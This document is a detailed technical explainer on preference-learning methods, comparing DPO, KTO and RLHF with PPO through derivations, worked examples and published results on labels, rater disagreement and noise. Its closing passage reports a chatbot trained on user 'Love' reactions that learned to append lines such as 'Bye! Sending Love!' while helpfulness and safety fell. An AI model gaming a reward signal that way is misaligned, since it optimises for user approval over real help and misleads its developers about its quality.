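The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail even when people rank responses consistently. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the assumption implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three percentages. Wills and colleagues show that the resulting error remains no matter how large the network or dataset is. It affects the usual reward model just as much, so it is not a reason to choose RLHF over DPO.

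DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then fail even with unlimited data that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. In its example, three equally likely responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter. Raising this parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, which makes the second response less likely even though it has the highest reward. With beta at 10, the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. Optimising the shared objective directly would lower the parameter instead. Language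 models are far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

A reward model can also be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the two procedures with unlimited data and exact optimisation, judging each policy by the shared objective under the true reward:

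| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better; equal if both can express the same rewards |

They cite InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, as a case where the two networks clearly differ in capacity.

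If 57.4% of people prefer A to B and the dataset contains many labels for that pair, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.3, which is the correct difference in reward. But datasets often have only one label per pair. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the policy overfits whatever the value of beta.

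This also weakens a theorem by Yang and colleagues, who argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the best policy favours a rejected response. Their proof assumes that each pair always receives the same label, and that assumption alone makes DPO's ideal margin infinite. If labels vary as Bradley-Terry predicts, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the best policy favours a rejected response.

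A separate reward model can also make better use of limited data. Shi and colleagues built a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. The number of comparisons needed grows with d for DPO, but only with k log d for a reward model fitted with a method that selects a few relevant features. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly 1,000 comparisons against 69, ignoring constants. The advantage depends on the reward being this simple and on using a fitting method suited to it.

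*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO's guarantee requires broader coverage than RLHF's. For DPO, the reference model, which the paper assumes wrote the stored responses, must give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy could write. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs more because its loss is computed only on stored responses. If probability shifts to some other response, as in a three-response example by Xu and colleagues, the loss may not reflect the shift. PPO samples from the policy, so it would eventually draw that response and apply the KL penalty.

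Song and colleagues' result for RLHF assumes a limit on the reward model's scores. It does not contradict the theorem by Swamy and colleagues, because a reward model with capped scores cannot express every reward that a policy's log-ratios can. Language models give every response some probability, but it can be so small that DPO's guarantee is of little use.

Song and colleagues tested whether the missing penalty matters in practice by adding a KL penalty, measured on fresh responses from the policy, to DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, the penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The result fits the theory, though the model was small even for 2024.

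**Exact optimisation.** Even if every other assumption holds, RLHF and DPO are equivalent only at the optimum. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods can share a solution but approach it by different paths and at different speeds. Real training runs usually stop before they reach it. Lambert writes that DPO steps exactly to the solution set by beta, which is true of the ideal solution. But with one label per pair, the ideal margin is infinite, so the learning rate and the number of passes through the data also determine how far the policy moves. This may help explain why, as Lambert recounts, DPO worked well only after developers discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

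## How does KTO learn from single labelled responses?

KTO learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. It compares a response's log-ratio with a baseline called the *reference point*, and training pushes the log-ratio above that baseline for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt because the term β log Z(x) cancels only in the difference between their implicit rewards. The shape of KTO's loss comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

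### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

The central part of prospect theory is the *value function*, which converts an outcome z into how good or bad it feels. KTO starts from the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

$$d=z-z_0,\qquad v=\begin{cases}d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (d\ge 0)\\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (d<0)\end{cases}$$

Here z₀ is the reference point, such as the amount of money a person already has, and d is the outcome's distance from it. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to this point, not by the final total. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of various gambles, and estimated α and λ from the answers. The median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

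Because α is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point. A gain of $200 feels about 1.84 times as good as a gain of $100. Because λ is above 1, people are loss-averse, and losing $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as winning $100 feels good. Based on this function alone, a person with the median values would accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could also win them at least about $251.

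The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out of KTO, on the grounds that people don't see the probabilities a language model gives to its possible responses.

### The loss

In KTO the outcome z is the response's log-ratio, written r_θ(x, y) below. Ethayarajh and colleagues made two changes to the value function. They replaced the power function with the logistic function σ, because the exponent made training numerically unstable (the slope of the power function is infinite at the reference point). They also replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones:

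$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

The constant λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label, and only keeps the loss from going below zero. Beta sets how quickly the curve levels off on either side of the reference point.

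In the running example, response A has a log-ratio of +2 and response B has −1. Suppose the reference point is 0.4, beta is 0.1 and both weights are 1. A is desirable and is 1.6 above the reference point, so its value is σ(0.16) = 0.540 and its loss is 0.460. B is undesirable and is 1.4 below the reference point, so its value is σ(0.14) = 0.535 and its loss is 0.465. Neither calculation uses the other response's log-ratio. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, every response has a loss of 0.5.

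In its exact form, the reference point also removes Z(x). Ethayarajh and colleagues define it as the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Under the best policy for the shared objective, a response's log-ratio is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). The average log-ratio contains the same log Z(x), so subtracting it leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\mathrm{KL}\;=\;\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

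A response therefore counts as a gain if its reward is higher than the policy's average for that prompt. This average acts much like the baseline in PPO, but KTO doesn't need a value model to learn it. In practice, KTO uses one reference point for several prompts, each with its own Z(x), so the cancellation is only approximate.

### Estimating the reference point

Measuring the KL divergence properly would require sampling responses from the policy during training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the responses in the current *microbatch*, the small group of examples that the hardware processes together. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. They then average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero:

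$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)}\Big),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1$$

If a microbatch of four gives mismatched log-ratios of 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the reference point for all four examples is their average, 0.4. If the average were −0.2, the reference point would be 0.

Using correctly matched pairs would save a pass through the networks, since KTO computes their log-ratios anyway. The researchers avoided them because people often picked these responses as especially good or bad answers to their prompts, which makes their log-ratios unusually high or low.

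The estimate is biased for several reasons. The responses come from the dataset rather than the policy, and they are paired with prompts they weren't written for. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate, though it also makes it less noisy. The policy may also learn to avoid undesirable responses whatever the prompt, which lowers their log-ratios even in mismatched pairs and so lowers the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a person's own reference point would be biased too, towards outputs they had recently judged. Almost any estimate could be defended that way, and a stronger reason to use this one is that it takes little compute.

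Developers can sometimes skip the estimate and set the reference point to zero. If they have already done SFT on the responses that KTO will treat as desirable, and use the SFT model as the reference model, the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary if there was no SFT stage or if the SFT data are not part of the KTO data.

No gradient passes through the reference point, so it is not a KL penalty that training minimizes. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain its role by saying that if the policy raises a desirable response's log-ratio in a blunt way, the KL divergence also rises and the loss doesn't improve. This is true of the loss, but the update still pushes every desirable response up and every undesirable one down, and the reference point affects only how strongly.

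With beta at 0.1, moving the reference point from 0 to 0.4 changes the strength of A's update by less than 1%. If the reference point were 20, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 20 would get an update 2.4 times as strong as it would with a reference point of zero, and an undesirable response with a log-ratio of −20 would get one about a sixth as strong. A high reference point therefore keeps updates from desirable responses strong for longer as their log-ratios rise, and weakens updates from undesirable responses sooner as their log-ratios fall.

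Implementations handle KTO's reference point differently. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source version, describes estimating it from mismatched prompts and responses, and advises at least four examples per step on each device because the estimate is poor with fewer. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving average over training. *Proximal Preference Optimization* defines the reference point using desirable responses with their own prompts, averaged per token, although KTO's inventors avoided these responses as unrepresentative. *LaneRoPE* (2026) drops the reference point to save computation. Results for "KTO" in different papers therefore do not always come from the same loss.

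### Why extreme examples stop counting

The gradient for a single example is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad z=r_\theta(x,y)-z_0$$

with a minus sign for desirable responses, whose probability training raises, and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The weight is largest, at 0.25, for a response exactly at the reference point. It shrinks towards zero on both sides, whereas DPO's weight shrinks only for pairs that the policy already orders correctly:

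| Distance in the right direction | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

*Beta is 0.1. For DPO, the distance is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. For KTO, it is how far the response lies on the side of the reference point that its label calls for.*

The top row contains the examples the policy gets most wrong. DPO gives these examples the most weight, while KTO gives them almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the update tends to zero as its log-ratio becomes extreme, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

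KTO learns little from responses with extreme log-ratios, which can help if the label is wrong. A response labelled desirable may have a very low log-ratio because somebody clicked the wrong button and the rest of the data implies that it is bad. But the log-ratio may also be low because the response is correct and hard to learn. The loss treats both cases the same way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore underfit complex data. They suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data.

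Beta sets how far from the reference point a response can be before its update fades. At a beta of 0.1, the weight falls to a tenth of its maximum 36 units from the reference point. For a 200-token response, a drop of that size means each token has become about 17% less probable on average, which a long training run could well produce. At a beta of 0.5, the weight falls to a tenth at a distance of about 7.

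*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) hypothesizes that this problem explains KTO's weak results in its experiments. Early updates on other data may lower the log-ratios of desirable responses that appear late in the pass, and by then the curve may be too flat for training to raise them again. *LaneRoPE* replaces the logistic function with a curve that levels off on only one side, to avoid losing the gradient at the start of training.

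DPO's update can also vanish, but for a different reason. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) studied pairs of responses that differed only in one value passed to a software tool. For such pairs, raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other nearly cancel out, even though the weight is large.

### Majorities and noisy labels

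The logistic curve has another consequence, which appears when people disagree. Suppose that 60% of labellers mark a response desirable and 40% mark it undesirable. With equal weights, and writing s for σ(β(r_θ − z₀)), the average KTO loss is

$$0.6\,(1-s)+0.4\,s\;=\;0.6-0.2\,s$$

The average loss falls steadily as s rises, so training keeps making the response more probable, just as it would if 99% of labellers approved. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average would be lowest at s = 0.6, about 4 units above the reference point, and training would stop there. KTO therefore learns which label is more common but not by how much. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the same result for ordinary classifiers trained with KTO's loss.

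Random mistakes in the labels do little harm for the same reason. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a response whose true loss is L has an average loss of 0.8L + 0.2(1 − L) = 0.2 + 0.6L, which is lowest where L is lowest. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proved this property for classifiers, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies it to preference pairs. However, the result concerns the minimum of the loss, which a real training run may not reach.

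Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people's preferences contradict each other, DPO's ideal policy can favour the minority's choice. If 60% of people prefer A to B and beta is 0.1, that policy still makes B more likely whenever the reference model makes B more than 58 times as probable as A. KTO's update always favours A, the majority's choice, if its two weights are equal. The researchers present this as an advantage in the worst case, but warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. Because the update favours A regardless of the reference model's probabilities, the loss alone does not keep KTO's policy close to that model. Only the fading update and the end of training limit how far the policy moves.

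### What happens when the loss changes

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of their design by changing them one at a time. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral-7B, and trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses. The largest differences appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

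| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Logarithmic curve, concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |

The straight line fails most clearly, probably because an undesirable response keeps affecting the update however improbable it becomes. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the policy can keep reducing the loss by making undesirable responses less likely, which damages other responses that share the same network weights. The reference point also no longer has any effect, because it changes only the strength of the update, which a straight line makes constant.

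The logarithmic curve, which replaces 1 − σ with −log σ, levels off for responses already on the right side of the reference point but not for those on the wrong side. It has the same shape as DPO's loss, and KTO with this curve scored close to DPO's 40.0 and 44.1. This suggests that KTO's lead on these two benchmarks came more from its usual curve than from its use of single responses.

The evidence for the reference point is weaker. Every GSM8K score in this comparison is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 problems. On a test of that size, chance alone can easily move a score by 3 or 4 points. The results also varied by task. On TyDi QA, which tests question answering in several languages, the logarithmic version scored 36.6 and standard KTO scored 31.2.

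Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) reported more favourable results with the logarithmic curve in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They used it to train models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, with the baseline set halfway between the average implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, their method did about as well as DPO, while on one of the two datasets KTO improved on the SFT model by only about half as much. The tests in which the curve did badly used a different baseline and a different measure of quality.

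### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues give their class of human-aware losses a formal definition. To belong, a loss must be an average of terms of the form

$$a_{x,y}\;v\Big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

plus a constant that depends only on the data. Here r_θ is the log-ratio multiplied by a chosen factor, a is a non-zero coefficient, v is a function that never decreases, and Q is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point. For KTO, v is the logistic curve and Q is the policy. For DPO, v is log σ and Q puts all its weight on the rejected response, so the rejected response is itself the reference point.

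PPO fits less naturally. The proof treats each token as a separate outcome and uses the policy's average as the reference point, so a token's value relative to that point corresponds to its advantage. But PPO's loss contains no log-ratio in the required form, so the proof defines an implied policy and an implied reference model that would produce one. The paper notes that these implied models are not unique.

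The definition of a human-aware loss requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion, so the straight-line version of KTO, which scored 6.1 on BBH, also qualifies. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses, DPO and their offline version of PPO, with two losses that don't meet the definition. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more. Two methods of each kind are too few to show that being human-aware caused the gap.

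### Does prospect theory explain why KTO works?

Tversky and Kahneman estimated their curve from choices about money, which people receive and care about. In KTO, the outcome is a change in a response's probability, which the labeller never sees. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom helped invent KTO, acknowledge that prospect theory is not guaranteed to extend to generated text. They restore the weighting function that KTO left out, and assume that people misjudge a model's probabilities the same way they misjudge the probabilities of gambles, because measuring this directly would be impractical.

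Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, is absent from KTO's default settings. Both weights are 1, which makes the curve equally steep for gains and losses. If the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, n_D and n_U, are unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac{3}{2}$$

After this correction, desirable examples count as much as undesirable ones or up to 50% more, whereas loss aversion would give undesirable examples more weight. Hugging Face recommends keeping the ratio of desirable to undesirable weight between 1 and 4/3. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave undesirable examples twice the weight, close to the 2.25 ratio found for monetary losses and gains, the BBH score fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest that weighting undesirable examples more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing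 toxic output. Popular accounts often miss this pattern. Roitman, for example, writes that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but lists default weights of 1 for both.

Even unequal weights would not reproduce loss aversion exactly. In prospect theory, the extra weight applies to outcomes below the reference point, but in KTO the weight depends on the label, so a desirable response below the reference point still gets λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention this difference and leave a closer match to future work.

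Diminishing sensitivity has more support, since the straight line did so badly. But the logistic curve bends far more than the curve it replaced. With α at 0.88, the original curve's slope 100 units from the reference point is still 58% of its slope at 1 unit. The logistic curve with beta at 0.1 loses 90% of its slope within 36 units and then becomes almost flat. The fading update, KTO's main difference from DPO, therefore comes mainly from the switch to the logistic curve.

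Jung and colleagues explain learning from single labels by treating the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that predicts whether a response is desirable. They train it with the standard logarithmic loss and prove that this loss, summed over a good and a bad response to the same prompt, is always greater than the DPO loss for the pair. For A and B, with no baseline, the sum is 1.243 and the DPO loss is 0.554. Pushing the sum low enough therefore forces the DPO loss down, even though no training step compares the two responses. The proof covers the logarithmic loss and not KTO's own, but it shows that a policy can learn from single labels what it would learn from pairs, without a model of how people feel about gains and losses.

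## What kind of judgement does each method learn from?

DPO learns from preference pairs, and KTO learns from responses with a two-way label, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. PPO needs only a number for each response the policy writes. Comparison tables usually list PPO's feedback as preferences or a reward, but preference pairs matter only if developers use them to train a reward model, which is a separate stage before PPO.

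| | What the method needs | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A score for every rollout | A reward model fitted to comparisons, ratings or thumbs; a program that tests the answer |
| DPO | Two responses to one prompt, one marked as better | Direct choices; any scores that put the two in order |
| KTO | One response marked desirable or undesirable | Thumbs; pass or fail; any scores with a cut-off |

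The reward PPO learns from can also combine several judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for ChatGPT with separately weighted reward signals based on correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response.

### One set of ratings in each format

Suppose people rate four responses from 1 to 7. P and Q answer one prompt, and R and S answer another.

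| Response | Rating | DPO pair | KTO label from splitting the pair | KTO label from a cut-off at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | Preferred to Q | Desirable | Desirable |
| Q | 5 | Rejected | Undesirable | Desirable |
| R | 3 | Preferred to S | Desirable | Undesirable |
| S | 1 | Rejected | Undesirable | Undesirable |

Paired data records which of two responses to a prompt was preferred, but not how good either one is. DPO therefore treats a choice between two good responses the same as a choice between two bad ones. A single pairwise label also omits how much better the preferred response is, although the Bradley-Terry model can recover this from many labels on the same pair.

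Shifting every reward for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the best policy under the shared objective, and preference pairs don't record such a shift. But Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it does change how much people value the responses under their model of utility. Pairs therefore omit some real information about how satisfied people are, but the proof doesn't show that training on that information would give a better policy.

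Splitting pairs for KTO causes a more obvious error, because it labels Q undesirable despite its rating of 5 and R desirable despite its rating of 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues converted preference datasets this way in their experiments, and they call the underlying assumption "naive". A rating cut-off labels Q and R correctly but discards the order within each class, so P and Q count as equally good. The KTO paper suggests giving extreme ratings more weight. If the weight were the distance from 4, P would count three times as much as Q.

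PPO can't use the four ratings directly, because its rollouts are new responses that nobody has rated. Developers can instead fit a reward model to the ratings by regression. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) did this by rescaling ratings to between 0 and 1 and minimising the squared error. Regression keeps both the level of the ratings and the gaps between them, but it relies on raters using the scale in the same way. A reward model can also draw on both ratings and comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, and combined the two kinds of reward model.

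Pass-or-fail tests don't always produce the pairs DPO needs. If a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and all eight fail, no attempt is better than another, so there is no pair to train on. KTO can still use all eight as undesirable examples, and PPO can use them with a reward of zero.

A single label for a whole program can still be too coarse, because a failed program's label also applies to its correct parts. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each function separately and added the resulting labels to KTO's loss. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on a hard coding benchmark rose by 11.5% relative to ordinary KTO. The original model solved 5.4% of those problems, so the gain was under one percentage point. When a language model replaced the tests, it labelled too many functions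 as failures, and training on its labels gave worse results.

Turning scores into pairs can lose useful information even when the scores come from a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared an online form of DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for training Meta's social chatbots on freshly sampled responses. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores several responses to a prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In a test with real users, the GRPO model did 1.52% better on a measure of how widely people engaged with it. The researchers thought GRPO probably did better because it uses the scores of all the responses. However, this was one test on one product, and the two losses also differ in other ways.

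### Are comparisons better than ratings?

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary feedback as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences. This is plausible for the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users give unprompted, but less clear for paid labellers, who have to read two responses whether they make one comparison or give two binary labels.

As a rough guide to the cost of automated labels, Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo (about $6 per thousand) and $600 for 46,500 comparisons (about $13 per thousand). Each comparison needed two queries, one for each order of the responses, to guard against a preference for whichever came first.

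Reported agreement between human labellers on comparisons ranges from about 63% in Bansal and colleagues' data to nearly 80% in *TaP* (2025), with InstructGPT's 73% in between. The tasks differed, and Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side called a tie, so the figures are not directly comparable. Studies that collected both formats for the same material are more informative:

- *Translation.* *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Raters agreed with one another about equally on comparisons (0.24) and five-point ratings (0.23). Adjusting for each rater's use of the scale raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. But raters were more consistent with their own earlier judgements when comparing (0.51 against 0.40).
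- *Aesthetic judgements.* *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that people agreed more when comparing. One rater gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81% of the time.

Differences in how people use a rating scale are a particular problem for KTO. A fixed cut-off labels a strict rater's good responses as undesirable. Developers can adjust for this if each rater has scored many responses, but not if a user has given only a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

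The two formats can also produce different judgements of the same responses. Bansal and colleagues turned people's ratings into comparisons and found that they matched direct comparisons of the same 500 pairs 40.6% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in 45% of pairs. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. People called 31% of the pairs equal when comparing directly, and Bansal and colleagues had to drop such ties when training a reward model on comparisons.

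Language-model judges seem to be more sensitive to style when they compare responses than when they score them separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs a judge had already decided and rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then changed its choice about 35% of the time when comparing, but only 9% when scoring each response separately. In another test, where both responses followed every instruction and differed only in style, the four judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of pairs but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Separate scores may be steadier partly because they are less sensitive to all differences, including differences in quality. The rewriting test also did not measure whether the judges were right.

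Results also depend on whether the final evaluation uses comparisons or ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. Tests of DPO and KTO usually measure win rates from comparisons, which may favour methods trained on comparisons.

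### How little data can KTO use?

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO mostly on preference pairs split into separate examples, so its good results might have depended on having both responses to each prompt. They tested this in two ways.

The first test trained Llama-7B with KTO after randomly discarding up to 90% of the desirable responses and keeping all the undesirable ones. With 90% discarded, one desirable response remained for every ten undesirable ones, and KTO trained on 55% of the original responses. To compensate, the undesirable weight was set to 1 and the desirable weight to 13.33. This made the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples 13.33 × 1 to 1 × 10, or 4 to 3, which is within the range the paper recommends. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

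DPO was easy to beat here, because it had shown almost no benefit over SFT at this model size in the paper's earlier experiments. The best weights also varied by dataset, with a 1:1 ratio working best on UltraFeedback.

KTO seems to need some undesirable examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it only on desirable responses, its average over six benchmarks was 31.1 with beta at 0.1 and 29.6 with beta at 0.01. SFT on the same data scored 29.7.

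The second test kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. This removed 72% of the training examples. GPT-4 compared the answers of the trained Mistral-7B models with those in the dataset:

| Training | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.488–0.562 |
| DPO | 0.600 | 0.563–0.637 |
| KTO, all responses | 0.652 | 0.616–0.688 |
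| KTO, one response per prompt | 0.631 | 0.595–0.667 |

The intervals for DPO and single-response KTO overlap, so the result supports "about as good with far less data" better than it supports "better".

Both tests removed pairs from the data, but each remaining response was still labelled desirable or undesirable because somebody had compared it with another answer to the same prompt. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has usually seen only one answer. The tests therefore show that KTO's loss doesn't need pairs, but they provide little evidence of how well it learns from ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

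### What happens when raters disagree?

The KTO paper's theorem that DPO's ideal policy can favour the minority's choice follows from DPO's average loss. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, and m is the margin between the two implicit rewards, that loss is

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(m)-0.4\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.6, which gives a margin of log 1.5, or 0.405. The margin is beta times the difference in log-ratios, so dividing by beta and taking exponentials gives the ideal policy:

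$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

With beta at 0.1, the first factor is about 58. If the reference model makes B 100 times as probable as A, DPO's ideal policy still makes B 1.7 times as probable, although most raters prefer A. The point at which this happens depends heavily on the size of the majority and on beta:

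| Share preferring A | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 9 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 81 |

*How many times as probable as A the reference model must make B before DPO's ideal policy favours B.*

For two 200-token responses, a ratio of 58 requires an average difference of only 0.02 in log-probability per token. Narrow majorities could therefore lose fairly often. This problem isn't specific to DPO, since the shared objective has the same best policy if the reward follows Bradley-Terry.

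If the two weights are equal, KTO's ideal policy always produces A, even with a majority of only 51%. With unequal weights, such as those used for imbalanced data, KTO doesn't necessarily follow the majority. It raises a response's probability whenever the response's share of desirable labels is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). That threshold is 50% with equal weights but only 7% with the weights from the imbalance test (λ_U = 1, λ_D = 13.33). Since about 9% of the labels in that test were desirable, KTO would have raised the probability of any response with close to average approval.

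Whether following the majority is a good idea depends on why people disagree. If a question has a correct answer and some raters make mistakes, the majority is usually the better guide. If people have different tastes or values, always producing the majority's choice means the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this conflicts with some theories of fairness, including John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst-off. They also warn that models influence their users' preferences, so wide use of such models could make those preferences more alike.

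DPO does not represent minority preferences much better. If the reference model makes A and B equally likely, beta is 0.1 and 60% of people prefer A, the trained policy chooses A over B 98% of the time. It would match the 60–40 split only if beta were 1. When DPO does favour the minority's choice, it is because the reference model already favoured it, not because DPO accounts for fairness. One alternative is to train separately for individuals or groups. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) builds on losses like KTO's to do this, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that cheap binary labels make it easier to gather feedback from under-represented groups.

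### Noisy labels and real thumbs

Random labelling mistakes may do less damage than their number suggests. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of chatbot responses and trained reward models on different selections of the labels. On test pairs where all three people agreed, a model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8% for the untrained baseline. The noisier training set was also larger, which may have made up for the noise. On test pairs with a single random label, all three models scored between 59% and 60.2%, so noise in the test data hid most of the improvement.

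That experiment concerned reward models. Szep and colleagues report that reward models tolerate up to 30% wrong labels, while DPO and its variants can be more sensitive to noise. They add that KTO does better than DPO on noisy data, but their source for this is the KTO paper.

Thumbs from real users contain systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers raised the share of these reactions in the training data to 10% and trained a reward model to predict them. They then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a reinforcement learning method other than PPO. Giving the Love reward a larger weight increased Love reactions by 28% in a live test, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight could also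 lead the model to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

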